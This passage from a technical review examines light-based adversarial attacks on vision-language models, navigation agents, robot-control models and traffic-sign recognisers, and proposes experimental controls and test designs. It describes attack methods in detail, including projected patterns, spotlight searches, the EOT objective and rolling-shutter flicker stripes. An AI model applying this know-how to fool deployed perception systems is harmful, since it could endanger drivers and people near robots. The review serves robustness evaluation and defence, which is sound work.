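| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random relighting caused 36% to 62% as much accuracy loss as optimised relighting. Some of this loss may come from the software, which redraws the image and can distort it. On a four-point scale of how natural the images looked, GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 3.65 and the randomly relit images averages of 2.24 to 2.56. Relighting the photographs with ordinary, even light would show how much of the loss the software causes by itself.

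The last column comes from *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, which introduced MSLA in April 2026. The method adds one coloured triangle of light to each image and chooses its position, size, shape and colour with a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and alters its best candidates. The researchers compared the results with clean images and earlier lighting attacks, but not with plain light or random triangles.

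That omission matters because the search could try 50 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds, and it stopped as soon as one caused an error. There is some evidence that the search itself helps, since OpenCLIP's accuracy fell only to 44%, instead of 29%, when a simpler measure of success guided the search. But we don't know how often a single random triangle would cause an error.

The simulated triangle is also 50% opaque, so it can hide part of the object as well as light it. Testing a plain grey triangle in the same place would show how many errors come from covering the object.

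The lighting changes also reduced accuracy on questions about the images. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% correctly for the originals, 59% after random relighting, 48% after optimised relighting and 24% with the MSLA triangle.

For the physical tests, the MSLA researchers shone a torch through a coloured sheet and a triangular cutout, and compared the videos with footage of the same scenes without the triangle. They describe higher attack success rates against EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than against OpenAI CLIP. In the digital test, however, OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy and EVA-CLIP the highest. The small number of physical scenes could explain this reversal, or the simulated triangles may not accurately reproduce how real light affects the models.

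### Changing the room light for navigation agents

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that follow written instructions in simulated homes in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*. The attacker controls one light that brightens or dims the whole home, with no spatial pattern. In the static attack, the attacker searches for a harmful intensity and keeps it for the whole episode. In the dynamic attack, the attacker also switches the light on and off at chosen moments.

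The control for the static attack uses a random light intensity for each episode. The control for the dynamic attack makes the same number of switches as the attack, but at random moments. The table gives the share of episodes that failed under the changed light, among those the agent completed in normal light. SPOC and FLaRe are navigation models.

| Model and task | Random intensity | Optimised intensity | Random switching | Optimised switching |
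|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.23% | 60.38% | 85.85% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.75% | 52.44% | 69.51% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.20% | 47.27% | 47.88% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.27% | 68.81% | 74.31% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.08% | 57.48% | 70.08% | 74.80% |

A random light intensity was enough to make 12.2% to 75% of episodes fail, depending on the task. The 75% figure may be unreliable, because the published percentages for that task are consistent with only eight qualifying episodes.

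The light may not have caused all of the failures. These agents choose actions from a probability distribution, so an agent could succeed at a task once and fail it again under identical conditions. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs in normal light. For SPOC's object search, their percentages fit 99 qualifying episodes for random intensity and 106 for optimised intensity, which suggests that performance in normal light varied between runs.

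The static attack can also try several intensities, stopping as soon as one makes the agent fail, while the random control tries only one. For FLaRe's object search, a single random intensity caused failure 12.2% of the time. Five independent tries at that rate would cause at least one failure in about 48% of episodes, almost exactly the success rate of the optimised attack. Real tries are not fully independent, because some episodes are easier to disrupt than others, so five might cause failure in fewer episodes. Even so, a fair comparison would give the random control as many tries as the search.

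Compared with switching at random, choosing when to switch added 19 percentage points to the failure rate when FLaRe had to fetch an object, but only about one point when SPOC had to visit every room.

### A spotlight on a robot's workspace

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their method, FLARE, searches for the spotlight colour, brightness, height and width that most disrupt the robot's movements. The spotlight contains no pattern. For the random control in simulation, they drew new spotlight settings for each episode.

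The table shows the share of simulated tasks that SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, completed in each of three groups from the LIBERO benchmark.

| Task group | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

The random spotlight caused between 62% and 91% of the total loss, so most of the vulnerability is to unfamiliar light in general. The attack's remaining advantage is probably not due to lucky tries, because the optimised settings stayed the same for all 500 episodes in each group.

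The random settings in this test included strong colours and high brightness. That may help explain why *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found similar models relatively resilient to lighting changes, although it tested a different set of models and conditions. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), researchers lit a real workspace with uniform blue, red, pink, green or warm white light. All the methods they tested did notably worse on the two tasks that required the robot to pick out particular blocks.

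Watanabe and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, but compared the optimised spotlight only with normal laboratory light. Under the spotlight, SmolVLA's success rate at putting a red ball in a bin fell from 67.5% to zero. The simulations suggest that an arbitrary spotlight could have caused much of this drop, but the physical test can't confirm it.

### How training for robustness removed sensitivity to colour

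Varying the colours and brightness of training images is a common way to make a model tolerate changes in lighting. When Watanabe and colleagues did this for SmolVLA, the spotlight lost almost all its effect in simulation. The retrained model completed 78.8% of the Spatial tasks under the optimised spotlight, compared with 79.4% in normal light.

The training made the model worse at using colour. The researchers had shifted hues by up to 180 degrees, so a red ball could appear blue or green while the correct action stayed the same. This made colour an unreliable clue, and the model could do better by relying on shape and position. The usual success rates didn't reveal the problem because the simulated tasks rarely required the robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour.

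Watanabe and colleagues first tested for reliance on colour by removing it from the test images. On the Object tasks, the original model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%, while the retrained model's barely changed, from 89.8% to 90.5%. This suggests that the retrained model relied less on colour, but it is not conclusive, because the training had also varied saturation down to zero. Having been trained on grey images, the model might have learned to manage without colour while still using it when available.

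A test on the real robot provides better evidence. The robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. The table compares SmolVLA's success rates on this task with those on the single-ball task, which doesn't require distinguishing colours. The last row shows results for ChromaGuard, a method in which the researchers varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness during training but left hue unchanged.

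| Training images | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Varied, including hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Varied, with hue fixed | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In normal light, the model trained with varied hues succeeded in 39 of 80 two-ball trials and picked the wrong colour in 37, so its choice of ball was no better than chance. The model trained with fixed hue saw the same changes in saturation during training but never picked the wrong colour in normal light. The varied hues therefore probably caused the first model's failure to tell the colours apart.

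*Planckian Jitter* (2022), an earlier study of image recognition, found a related problem with standard colour variation. Leaving random greyscale images out of training significantly improved the model's sensitivity to colour.

Keeping the hue fixed did not solve the problem for every model. Watanabe and colleagues also tested π0.5, another robot-control model, which succeeded in only 47.5% of two-ball trials in normal light before any robustness training. ChromaGuard raised this to 51.3%, and every remaining failure involved the wrong ball. They suspect that π0.5's original training left it poor at distinguishing colours.

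Given this trade-off, a model can appear robust in lighting tests because it has stopped using information that the light would distort. Researchers should therefore include tasks that need colour and check performance on them in normal light as well as under attack.

### Controls needed before crediting a pattern

Each control in the table rules out a different explanation for an error under a projected pattern.

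| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same scene without added light, recorded several times | The model was already wrong or its answers were unstable |
| Uniform light from the same source, with the same average brightness and coverage | The added light caused the error |
| A random pattern with similar colours and contrast | Any uneven light would have caused the error |
| A random search with as many tries as the attack | The attack succeeded because it had more chances |

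Any claim about a projected pattern needs at least a plain-light control. The camera should use the same automatic settings in every condition, because fixing the exposure for the control would remove one way that added light affects the image. If the attack's average brightness varies, the control should cover the same range.

Existing datasets can help show what happens without an attacker. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of real photographs taken with the lights on or off and with different camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor that uses printed images under six kinds of lighting, with five automatic-exposure photographs of each scene. Comparing a model's answers across those five photographs would show how much they vary when nobody changes the scene.

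A pattern made for another model can also serve as a control, because it adds similar light without targeting the model under test. In the stop-sign experiments, patterns made for the detectors never fooled Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux, so the added light alone is very unlikely to explain Gtsrb-CNN's errors under the pattern made for it.

The distinction between errors from plain light and errors from crafted patterns matters most when choosing a defence. A filter that detects adversarial patterns would not catch the error on the toy airplane under white light, but training on more varied lighting might help prevent it. For someone deciding whether a robot is safe to use near a bright lamp, an error under plain light is as serious as one under a crafted pattern, and it is more likely to happen by accident.

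## Why must a light-based attack work across environments, and how far can it?

A light-based attack must work across environments because the attacker does not control the ambient light, the camera's exposure and position, or the background scene. Several of these change as a vehicle approaches a sign, and all can differ between vehicles or days. Researchers have computed single projected patterns that often fool several classifiers from many camera positions, but changes in ambient light have been harder to handle. The flickering-light attack in *Invisible Perturbations* uses separate signals for separate light levels because attempts to compute one signal for widely varying light failed.

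### Why one misread frame proves little

A camera on a moving car photographs a sign many times, and the car's software can combine the results. Wang, Xie and colleagues found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a sign from the moment they detect it until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the system report a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once.

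Suppose a car takes 20 frames of a stop sign during each approach, and a projection hides the sign in 90% of all frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But neighbouring frames share the same ambient light and nearly the same angle and exposure, so failures tend to cluster. The table shows three ways to get the same 90%.

| Where the failures occur | Approaches in which the sign stays hidden throughout |
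|---|---|
| In random frames | 12% |
| In every frame of one approach in ten | 90% |
| In the last two frames of every approach | 0% |

Results resemble the second row when conditions such as weather differ between approaches, and the third row when conditions such as distance change during an approach. At the 77% miss rate from the stop-sign road test, a detector would miss the sign in all 20 frames of an approach less than 1% of the time if the misses were independent. If the misses were clustered, that figure could be anywhere from zero to 77%.

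Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four car models, using printed patches instead of light. The patches had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car, and model used to compute the patch. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The whole gap can't be attributed to memory, because the patches were computed on other models and may have transferred badly. A separate calculation, which isolates the effect of memory better, found that some attacks' success rates fell from about 50% to 90% by the older measures to 6.6% or less once memory was accounted for, even when the attacker knew the model completely.

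When a recognition system remembers the signs it detects, making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one, because a hiding attack must succeed in every frame while an appearing attack needs only one. At a success rate of 50% per frame, over five independent frames, a hiding attack would have a 3% chance of success and an appearing attack a 97% chance. Wang and colleagues report that the gap can be 93.8 percentage points or more.

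Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* that a dangerous attack should produce the same wrong label over consecutive frames. If the label keeps changing, the car's software may detect the fault and stop the car or return control to the driver. An untargeted success rate counts 20 different wrong labels as 20 successes, so it can overstate the danger.

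### The EOT objective

Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this problem by searching for one perturbation with the best average effect over many simulated viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for printed images and objects. The attacker looks for the altered appearance x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

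- x is the object's original appearance, and x′ is its altered appearance.
- t is one viewing condition, such as a particular angle, distance and brightness. It turns the object's appearance into an image.
- E is the average over conditions drawn from a distribution, T. The attacker chooses T, which sets the range of conditions and how often each one occurs.
- P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, y, when it receives that image.
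- d is the visible difference between the altered and original objects under the same condition, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference.

The algorithm can't test every possible condition, so at each step it draws a sample of them, computes which small change to x′ would most improve the average over that sample, and makes that change. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 simulated views per step.

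Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier gave the turtle the target label in 82% of photographs and the correct label in 2%, while the baseball got the target label in 59% and the correct label in 10%. The classifier labeled the unaltered prints correctly every time.

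This is strong evidence that one printed pattern can work from many angles, but the evidence on light and background is weaker. During optimisation, the researchers multiplied the image's brightness by factors from 0.5 to 2 and put the object in front of plain colours instead of real scenes. They show the turtle being classified as a rifle in three very different kinds of light, but they give no light readings.

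The same brightness factor can simulate a sunnier day for a printed pattern but not for a projected one. It brightens the whole image, whereas sunshine on a projection increases only the ambient light. A useful simulation therefore has to change the ambient light separately from the attacker's light, as *Invisible Perturbations* does.

### What a wider range of conditions costs

A pattern that must work under many conditions may work less well under each one. For example, if an attacker can make only 10 units of alteration, and the features that matter from the left of an object have no effect from the right, a pattern that must work from both sides has to divide those units between them.

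| Pattern | Effect from the left | Effect from the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Made for the right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Made for both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If an error requires an effect of 4, the shared pattern works from both sides and is the best choice. If it requires 6, the shared pattern fails from both sides, while each specialised pattern still works from one. The averages are identical, so an average alone doesn't show where an attack works. The logarithm in the EOT objective helps somewhat, because it heavily penalises any condition where the target label's probability is near zero.

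Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. Their simulated 3D objects needed about 100 times as much colour change per pixel as their flat images, which had to remain adversarial under only modest rotation and rescaling. The two experiments also used different objects and different ways of setting λ, so the factor of 100 only roughly indicates how much a wider distribution increases the required perturbation. Athalye and colleagues also note that EOT fails if the distribution is too wide. For example, no perturbation could work if the camera replaced every pixel with a random value.

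Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, measured this trade-off more directly for patches added digitally to images. They optimised patches for 100 target labels over different ranges of rotation, then tested them at every angle. Patches made for a wide range had a lower peak success rate but a higher average success rate than patches made for a narrow range.

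Patches optimised for random positions in the image were nearly as successful as those optimised for the most influential positions, but success dropped sharply when the patch's side was less than about 30% of the image's. Fendley and colleagues did not vary the light, so their results can't be used to estimate how much success an attack would lose by covering more light levels.

A light-based attacker can do less to make up for this loss. The designer of a printed pattern can make it larger or more conspicuous, but a projector has a maximum output, and the contrast of its pattern falls with the light ratio. Once the pattern uses the projector's full range, widening the distribution to include brighter surroundings can only weaken the attack in other environments.

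### How flickering light becomes stripes

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes an image row by row. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to see, different rows record different amounts of its light, and the image contains horizontal stripes that nobody at the scene can see. *Invisible Perturbations* computed a flicker for red, green and blue lamps so that the coloured stripes would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label.

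They model the brightness of a pixel in row y as

I = I_amb + I_sig × g(y)

I_amb is the pixel's brightness under ambient light alone, and I_sig is the brightness the lamp would add at full, steady power. g(y) is the lamp's average output, from 0 to 1, while row y is exposed. Only g changes from row to row, so each stripe has a single tint across the image. This gives the attacker far less freedom than a projector would.

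Exposure time determines how fine the stripes can be. The test camera had 3,024 rows and started exposing a new one about every 10 microseconds. With a long exposure, neighbouring rows collect light over almost the same period, so they record almost the same average brightness.

| Exposure time | Rows that start during one exposure | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 50 | about 94% |
| 1/750 s | 133 | about 94% |
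| Longer than 1/250 s | more than 400 | Attack stops working |

The 94% figure is favourable because the researchers targeted labels that the stripes could easily produce, after finding that they could not pick labels at random. Even among these labels, success in simulation ranged from 99% for a coffee mug misread as perfume to 10% for a soccer ball misread as a thimble. When they photographed an object from varied angles and distances, the physical success rate was 84% at 1/2000 of a second and 72% at 1/750.

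The attack also worked better when the lamp supplied a larger share of the light. In the simulations, the average pixel value was 85 under ambient light and 160 with the lamp at full power. The researchers chose these values to match their physical tests. Once the gamma correction is reversed, they imply that the lamp at full power supplied about three times as much light as everything else. The stop-sign projector exceeded the ambient light by a similar ratio when the ambient light was about 270 lux.

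Bright surroundings wash out this attack's stripes, but they also make the camera shorten its exposure, which sharpens the stripes. Surroundings can therefore be too dark for the attack as well as too bright. The stop-sign camera's exposure was 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, more than twice the 1/250 of a second (4 milliseconds) at which the stripes stop working. If its exposure kept falling in proportion to the light, it would reach 1/250 of a second at about 1,300 lux and 1/750 of a second at about 4,000 lux. To supply three quarters of that light, the lamp would have to put 3,000 lux on the object. Cameras differ, and some use higher gain to keep exposures short in dim light.

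The attack also depends on how much of the image the object fills. In simulation, it remained stable until the object filled 10% or less, at which point the classifier was also less sure of the unattacked object. A distant sign fills much less than that. If it spans only 50 rows, the camera reads the whole sign in about half a millisecond, so even with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the lamp's light can change only gradually from the top of the sign to the bottom. Cropping and enlarging the sign would not restore the missing stripes.

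### Separate signals for separate light levels

The researchers used EOT to design the flicker for conditions they could not control. They varied the object's rotation, position and size, the errors in the recorded colours, and the moment the camera started each image, which determines where the stripes fall. They also multiplied the ambient image's pixel values by factors from 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to about 0.6 to 1.5 times the original ambient light after reversing the gamma correction.

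When they tried a much wider range of ambient light, the optimisation did not converge on a signal that worked. They don't explain why, but the brightest conditions may have left the lamp too little contrast for any signal to succeed. Those conditions would still contribute the largest errors to the average, so the optimisation would keep adjusting the signal for them, even if that made it worse in conditions where it could work.

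They solved this by computing one signal for each interval of ambient light and each common exposure time, and switching between them. By the estimate above, two intervals would cover 120 to 600 lux, but the range from an overcast sunset to full sun would take about nine. The signals for the brightest intervals would probably be useless, because switching changes the pattern but not the lamp's power. Lovisotto and colleagues also matched their stop-sign patterns to the illuminance, indoors and on the road.

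Switching between signals suits ambient light because the light level is roughly the same for every camera near the object at any given time. It is less useful for exposure or viewpoint, because two cars may approach the same sign with different cameras and from different angles, and a signal chosen for one may fail on the other. An attacker who wants to fool every car despite these differences needs a single pattern that works on all of them.

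Guo and colleagues took adaptation further, continuously adjusting the light to match an approaching car's position in order to keep the stripes stable on a traffic sign. Stripes drift through the image unless the flicker repeats at exactly the camera's frame rate. Even if they stay still in the image, the sign moves and grows as the car gets closer, so different stripes cover it.

Outdoors, the untargeted version succeeded in up to 94% of frames and the targeted version in up to 97%. Both versions required the camera's specifications, and the targeted one also required physical access to the vehicle to learn when its camera started each frame. These best-case rates are for an attack adapted to one known car, so they are not evidence that a single light signal would fool passing traffic in general.

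### Projected patterns for more classifiers and viewpoints

Research on projector attacks has moved from patterns made for a single set of conditions towards patterns designed for many. *SPAA* took the first approach. For each scene, the researchers projected 500 images, photographed the results and trained a neural network to predict how any new pattern would look to the camera. They used this network to optimise a separate pattern for each classifier, while the light, the objects and the camera stayed the same.

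Under these conditions, targeted success across 13 scenes ranged from 42% to 73% for the faintest patterns and from 77% to 98% for the strongest, depending on the classifier. Untargeted attacks fooled every classifier in every scene, except that the faintest patterns fooled Inception v3 in only 11 of the 13. The researchers list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of their method.

*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) optimises one pattern against three classifiers at once and tests it in ten scenes with seven camera settings (the original position, four other angles and two changes of zoom). *VIPA* (November 2026) also targets three classifiers but includes 18 camera positions in the optimisation. The paper compares it with the two earlier methods from 20 new positions in each of five scenes. The table gives average success rates from both sets of tests.

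| Method | Untargeted, *CAPAA* tests | Untargeted, *VIPA* tests | Targeted, *VIPA* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPAA*, one pattern per classifier | 64.7% | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| *CAPAA*, one pattern per classifier | 61.8% | not tested | not tested |
| *CAPAA*, one pattern for all three | 82.0% | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| *VIPA*, one pattern per classifier | not tested | 67.1% | 21.8% |
| *VIPA*, one pattern for all three | not tested | 74.9% | 32.0% |

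In both sets of tests, patterns that had to fool three classifiers did better than otherwise similar patterns made for only one, even though a wider range of conditions might be expected to weaken an attack. This is probably because the simulations are imperfect. A pattern made for one classifier may rely on details that the real projector and camera don't reproduce, but fooling three requires features that survive small errors. Covering more conditions can therefore help until they start to require conflicting changes to the pattern.

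The advantage mostly disappeared on classifiers that were not part of the optimisation. Li and colleagues tested four of these, and *CAPAA* fooled them in 29% to 58% of cases, only about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than *SPAA*. The researchers' term for the method, "classifier-agnostic", is therefore too broad, because the pattern works well on the classifiers that the attacker prepared for but much less well on others.

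*CAPAA* also concentrates the pattern on the parts of the object that most influence the classifiers, which was meant to make the attack more robust to changes in camera position. Without this feature, the average success rate was still 82.0%, but the pattern was somewhat more visible. In a separate test on a teddy bear with four classifiers, success fell from 93.8% at the original camera position to 48.8% across different positions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully solve this problem, because it optimises the pattern from only one position.

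The researchers behind *VIPA* tested the value of more positions in three newly built scenes.

| Camera positions in the optimisation | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

This is good evidence that preparing an attack for more viewpoints helps it work from new ones. One drawback is that the pattern became more visible. In the untargeted tests, the average colour change was about 12% larger with 18 positions than with one. The comparison doesn't show whether the 18-position pattern was weaker than a specialised pattern at the position the specialised pattern was made for, though the results of Fendley and colleagues suggest it would be.

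The untargeted rates may be somewhat too high. For each classifier, the researchers defined the correct answer as the label it gave most often across positions under plain grey light. If a new position alone would have changed the label, the error still counts as a success for the attack. Targeted rates are less affected, because an accidental error would rarely match the target label.

Success also varied between scenes. With all 18 positions, the method's success rate was 90.9% in the three new scenes but 74.9% in the original five, and its targeted success rate was 51.5% compared with 32.0%. In one of the original scenes, the 20 test positions covered a wide range of angles but were all between 63 and 75 centimetres away, so the tests provide little evidence about a camera that approaches from a distance. Each scene needs its own calibration, and even a slight movement of the object can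 misalign the pattern.

None of the three projector methods was tested across different levels of ambient light.

| Attack | What one pattern or signal had to cover | Ambient light in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| *SPAA* | One classifier and one camera position | Fixed for each scene |
| *CAPAA* | Three classifiers and one camera position | Not varied |
| *VIPA* | Three classifiers and 18 camera positions | Not varied |
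| *Invisible Perturbations* | One classifier, many simulated views and small changes in ambient light | Varied, with a separate signal for each level |

*VIPA* learns the ambient light from photographs of the scene and then treats it as constant, so its success from new viewpoints doesn't show whether it would work if that light changed. The closest test of fixed patterns in very different light is still by Hoory and colleagues. Their screen patterns lost about half or more of their success in the midday sun, even though the researchers had varied the brightness during optimisation.

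## How should tests vary lighting and background?

Tests should combine every light level with every background, and in each combination compare the crafted pattern with plain light and with no added light. A test that changes one thing at a time can't show whether a new background makes an attack fail at a lower light level. Filming every combination is slow, so researchers also use edited photographs, simulators and reconstructed scenes, but they rarely check the simulated light against real light.

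### What a report needs to record

A name or a rank is not enough to describe a light level. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch at five light levels, labelled 1 to 5. The attacks weakened as the light increased. But level 5 could be a bright office or a sunny street, so we can't compare the result with other experiments. Without exposure settings, we also can't tell whether glare, overexposure or something else weakened the patches.

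| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Lux at the object, with and without the added light | The difference is the attacker's illuminance |
| Light ratio | It allows comparison between light sources of different power |
| Exposure time, gain and white balance for each image | They change the pattern's brightness and colour in the image |
| Object's size in the image, in pixels | It separates the effect of the background from that of distance |
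| Photograph of the background, and its brightness relative to the object | A label such as "street" covers very different scenes, and a bright one shortens the exposure |
| Baseline error in the same light and against the same background | Some errors would occur without the attack |

Testers should place the light meter at the object's surface, facing the same way as the surface. Outdoors, they should take readings before and after each trial, because clouds and sunset can change the light within minutes. For infrared attacks, they should also measure infrared power, which lux does not include.

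Reports should also explain how they account for baseline error, because two common methods give different numbers. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) digitally added patches to real photographs of road signs and calculated the success rate only from signs that the detector found without the patch. By that measure, a small patch fooled the Faster R-CNN detector 39.2% of the time. The detector's miss rate across all signs rose from 20.2% without the patch to 50.5% with it, so subtracting the baseline gives 30.3 percentage points. *AdvScene* subtracts the baseline and calls the result "attack gain".

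### A design with 60 cells

Suppose a tester wants to know when a projection onto a stop sign works. The projector adds an average of 800 lux to the sign.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Ambient light on the sign | 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 lux |
| Background | Street with bright sky, street with dark trees, bright plain wall, dark plain wall |
| Added light | None, plain light, crafted pattern |

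Five light levels, four backgrounds and three conditions make 60 combinations, or cells. Each light level is about three times the one before, so the light ratio falls to about a third at each step, from 8 to 0.08. Equal steps in lux would put most of the measurements in bright light, where the projection has probably already failed.

The four backgrounds separate two effects. Comparing the streets with the walls shows whether context helps the model recognise the sign. Comparing the bright backgrounds with the dark ones shows whether the camera's exposure matters. The illuminance on the sign has to stay the same when the background changes, or the test will confuse the effect of the lighting with that of the background.

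The plain light should have the same average illuminance on the sign as the pattern, since plain light alone caused most of the drop in scores in *Projecting Trouble*. The tester should run the conditions in random order, so that a warming lamp or a slow change in daylight doesn't affect one more than another.

Testers should also report whether they used the same pattern at every light level. Reusing one pattern measures the range of light levels at which it works. Computing a new pattern for each level, as Lovisotto and colleagues did for the stop sign, shows how well an attacker could do by adapting to the light.

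### How to read an interaction

Light and background interact if the effect of brighter light depends on the background. The table shows invented error rates for four combinations of light and background.

| Background | Ambient light (lux) | No added light | Plain light | Crafted pattern | Pattern's contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wall | 300 | 4% | 10% | 90% | 80 |
| Dark wall | 1,000 | 4% | 6% | 66% | 60 |
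| Street with trees | 300 | 2% | 6% | 86% | 80 |
| Street with trees | 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 14% | 10 |

The last column shows the pattern's contribution, which is the error rate under the pattern minus the rate under plain light. Brighter light reduces this contribution by 20 points in front of the wall and by 70 points in front of the street. The interaction is the difference between these reductions, 50 points. Averaged over the two backgrounds, the contribution falls by 45 points, from 80 to 35, which is far from the reduction in front of either background.

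An interaction in error rates doesn't prove that the background changed how much damage the pattern did. In the earlier example with margins, the attack failed at a lower light level in front of the street only because the sign started with a larger margin there. Testers should record the model's scores as well as its errors. If brighter light restores about the same amount of margin against both backgrounds, the effects of light and background are separate.

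Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a single rate. With 50 independent trials in each cell, the 95% interval for the 50-point interaction above runs from about 25 to 75 points. An interaction half as large would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Testing printed camouflage at a single light level can give misleading results. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied several designs to a model car and photographed it in "strong", "normal" and "low" light, but did not give lux values. The table shows the YOLOv3 detector's average precision. A lower score means the camouflage works better.

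| Design | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GCAC, an earlier design | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA-E2E, an earlier design | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The two earlier designs look equally effective in normal light, but in low light GCAC almost stops working, while RAUCA-E2E still halves the detector's score. The detector did equally well on the plain car at all three light levels, so the light alone doesn't explain the difference.

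### Why video frames are not independent trials

Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 of 50 independent trials. The observed rate is 80%, but another 50 trials would probably give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval is about 67% to 89%.

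The formula works only if the trials are independent. Frames from one video aren't, because their successes and failures tend to cluster. For example, in five drives past a sign, with 300 frames each, the attack might succeed in every frame of four drives and in no frame of the fifth.

| Unit counted | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1,200 of 1,500 | 78% to 82% |
| Drives | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |

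The first interval is far too narrow, since filming at a higher frame rate would shrink it further without adding any new conditions. Real videos usually fall between these extremes. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that the frames are worth is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of frames, m is the number per video, and r is the correlation between results in the same video. Even if r is only 0.1, the 1,500 frames are worth about 49 independent trials.

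For each new trial of the sign test, the tester should set up the camera again at a newly drawn position, let the exposure settle and take a new light reading. Fifty trials in each of 60 cells make 3,000 trials, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. A tester could save time by using the same 50 camera positions in every cell, which would also make comparisons between cells more precise. The results would cover only one sign and one pattern, and extending them to others would require testing more of both.

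### Real captures, edited photographs and simulators

Only physical tests are certain to use light that behaves like real light, but they are hard to repeat exactly. Bagley and colleagues reduced this problem by working in a laboratory with controlled lighting, using life-size cardboard cut-outs instead of people and showing each patch on a screen. They could then change the patch without moving anything else. They tested distances from 2 to 9 metres and several angles, and compared each patch with a black screen and with random noise.

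The screen makes comparisons between patches fairer, but it emits light, so the results may not apply to printed patches in brighter surroundings. Random noise is a better control than a black screen, which adds almost no light. Even in this set-up, the attack's strength sometimes jumped from one distance to the next. Bagley and colleagues suggest ambient light and losses in the camera as possible causes.

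Edited photographs allow much larger tests. *REAP* contains 14,651 signs in real street photographs. To match a patch to the light in each photograph, Hingun and colleagues replace the patch's pixel values P with αP + β, where α adjusts contrast and β adjusts brightness. They estimate both numbers from the darkest and brightest parts of the real sign.

They checked this method by photographing 11 real signs with and without a patch, in four scenes with different lighting. The typical error was 0.110 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 levels out of 255. That is a rough match, but leaving out the lighting step made the attacks look much stronger, raising their success rate by 23 percentage points against the YOLOF detector and 14 points against Faster R-CNN.

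However, each photograph records only one light level, so the tester can't see the same sign at noon and at dusk. The method also suits printed patches better than projections, because a photograph of an ordinary sign doesn't show the light ratio.

Simulators can change the light while everything else stays the same. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026), a study of driving in the dark, used fixed random seeds to put the same obstacles on the road at simulated noon, sunset and night, with five laps under each condition. Huang and colleagues' AttackScenes dataset also repeats each virtual scene at three light levels.

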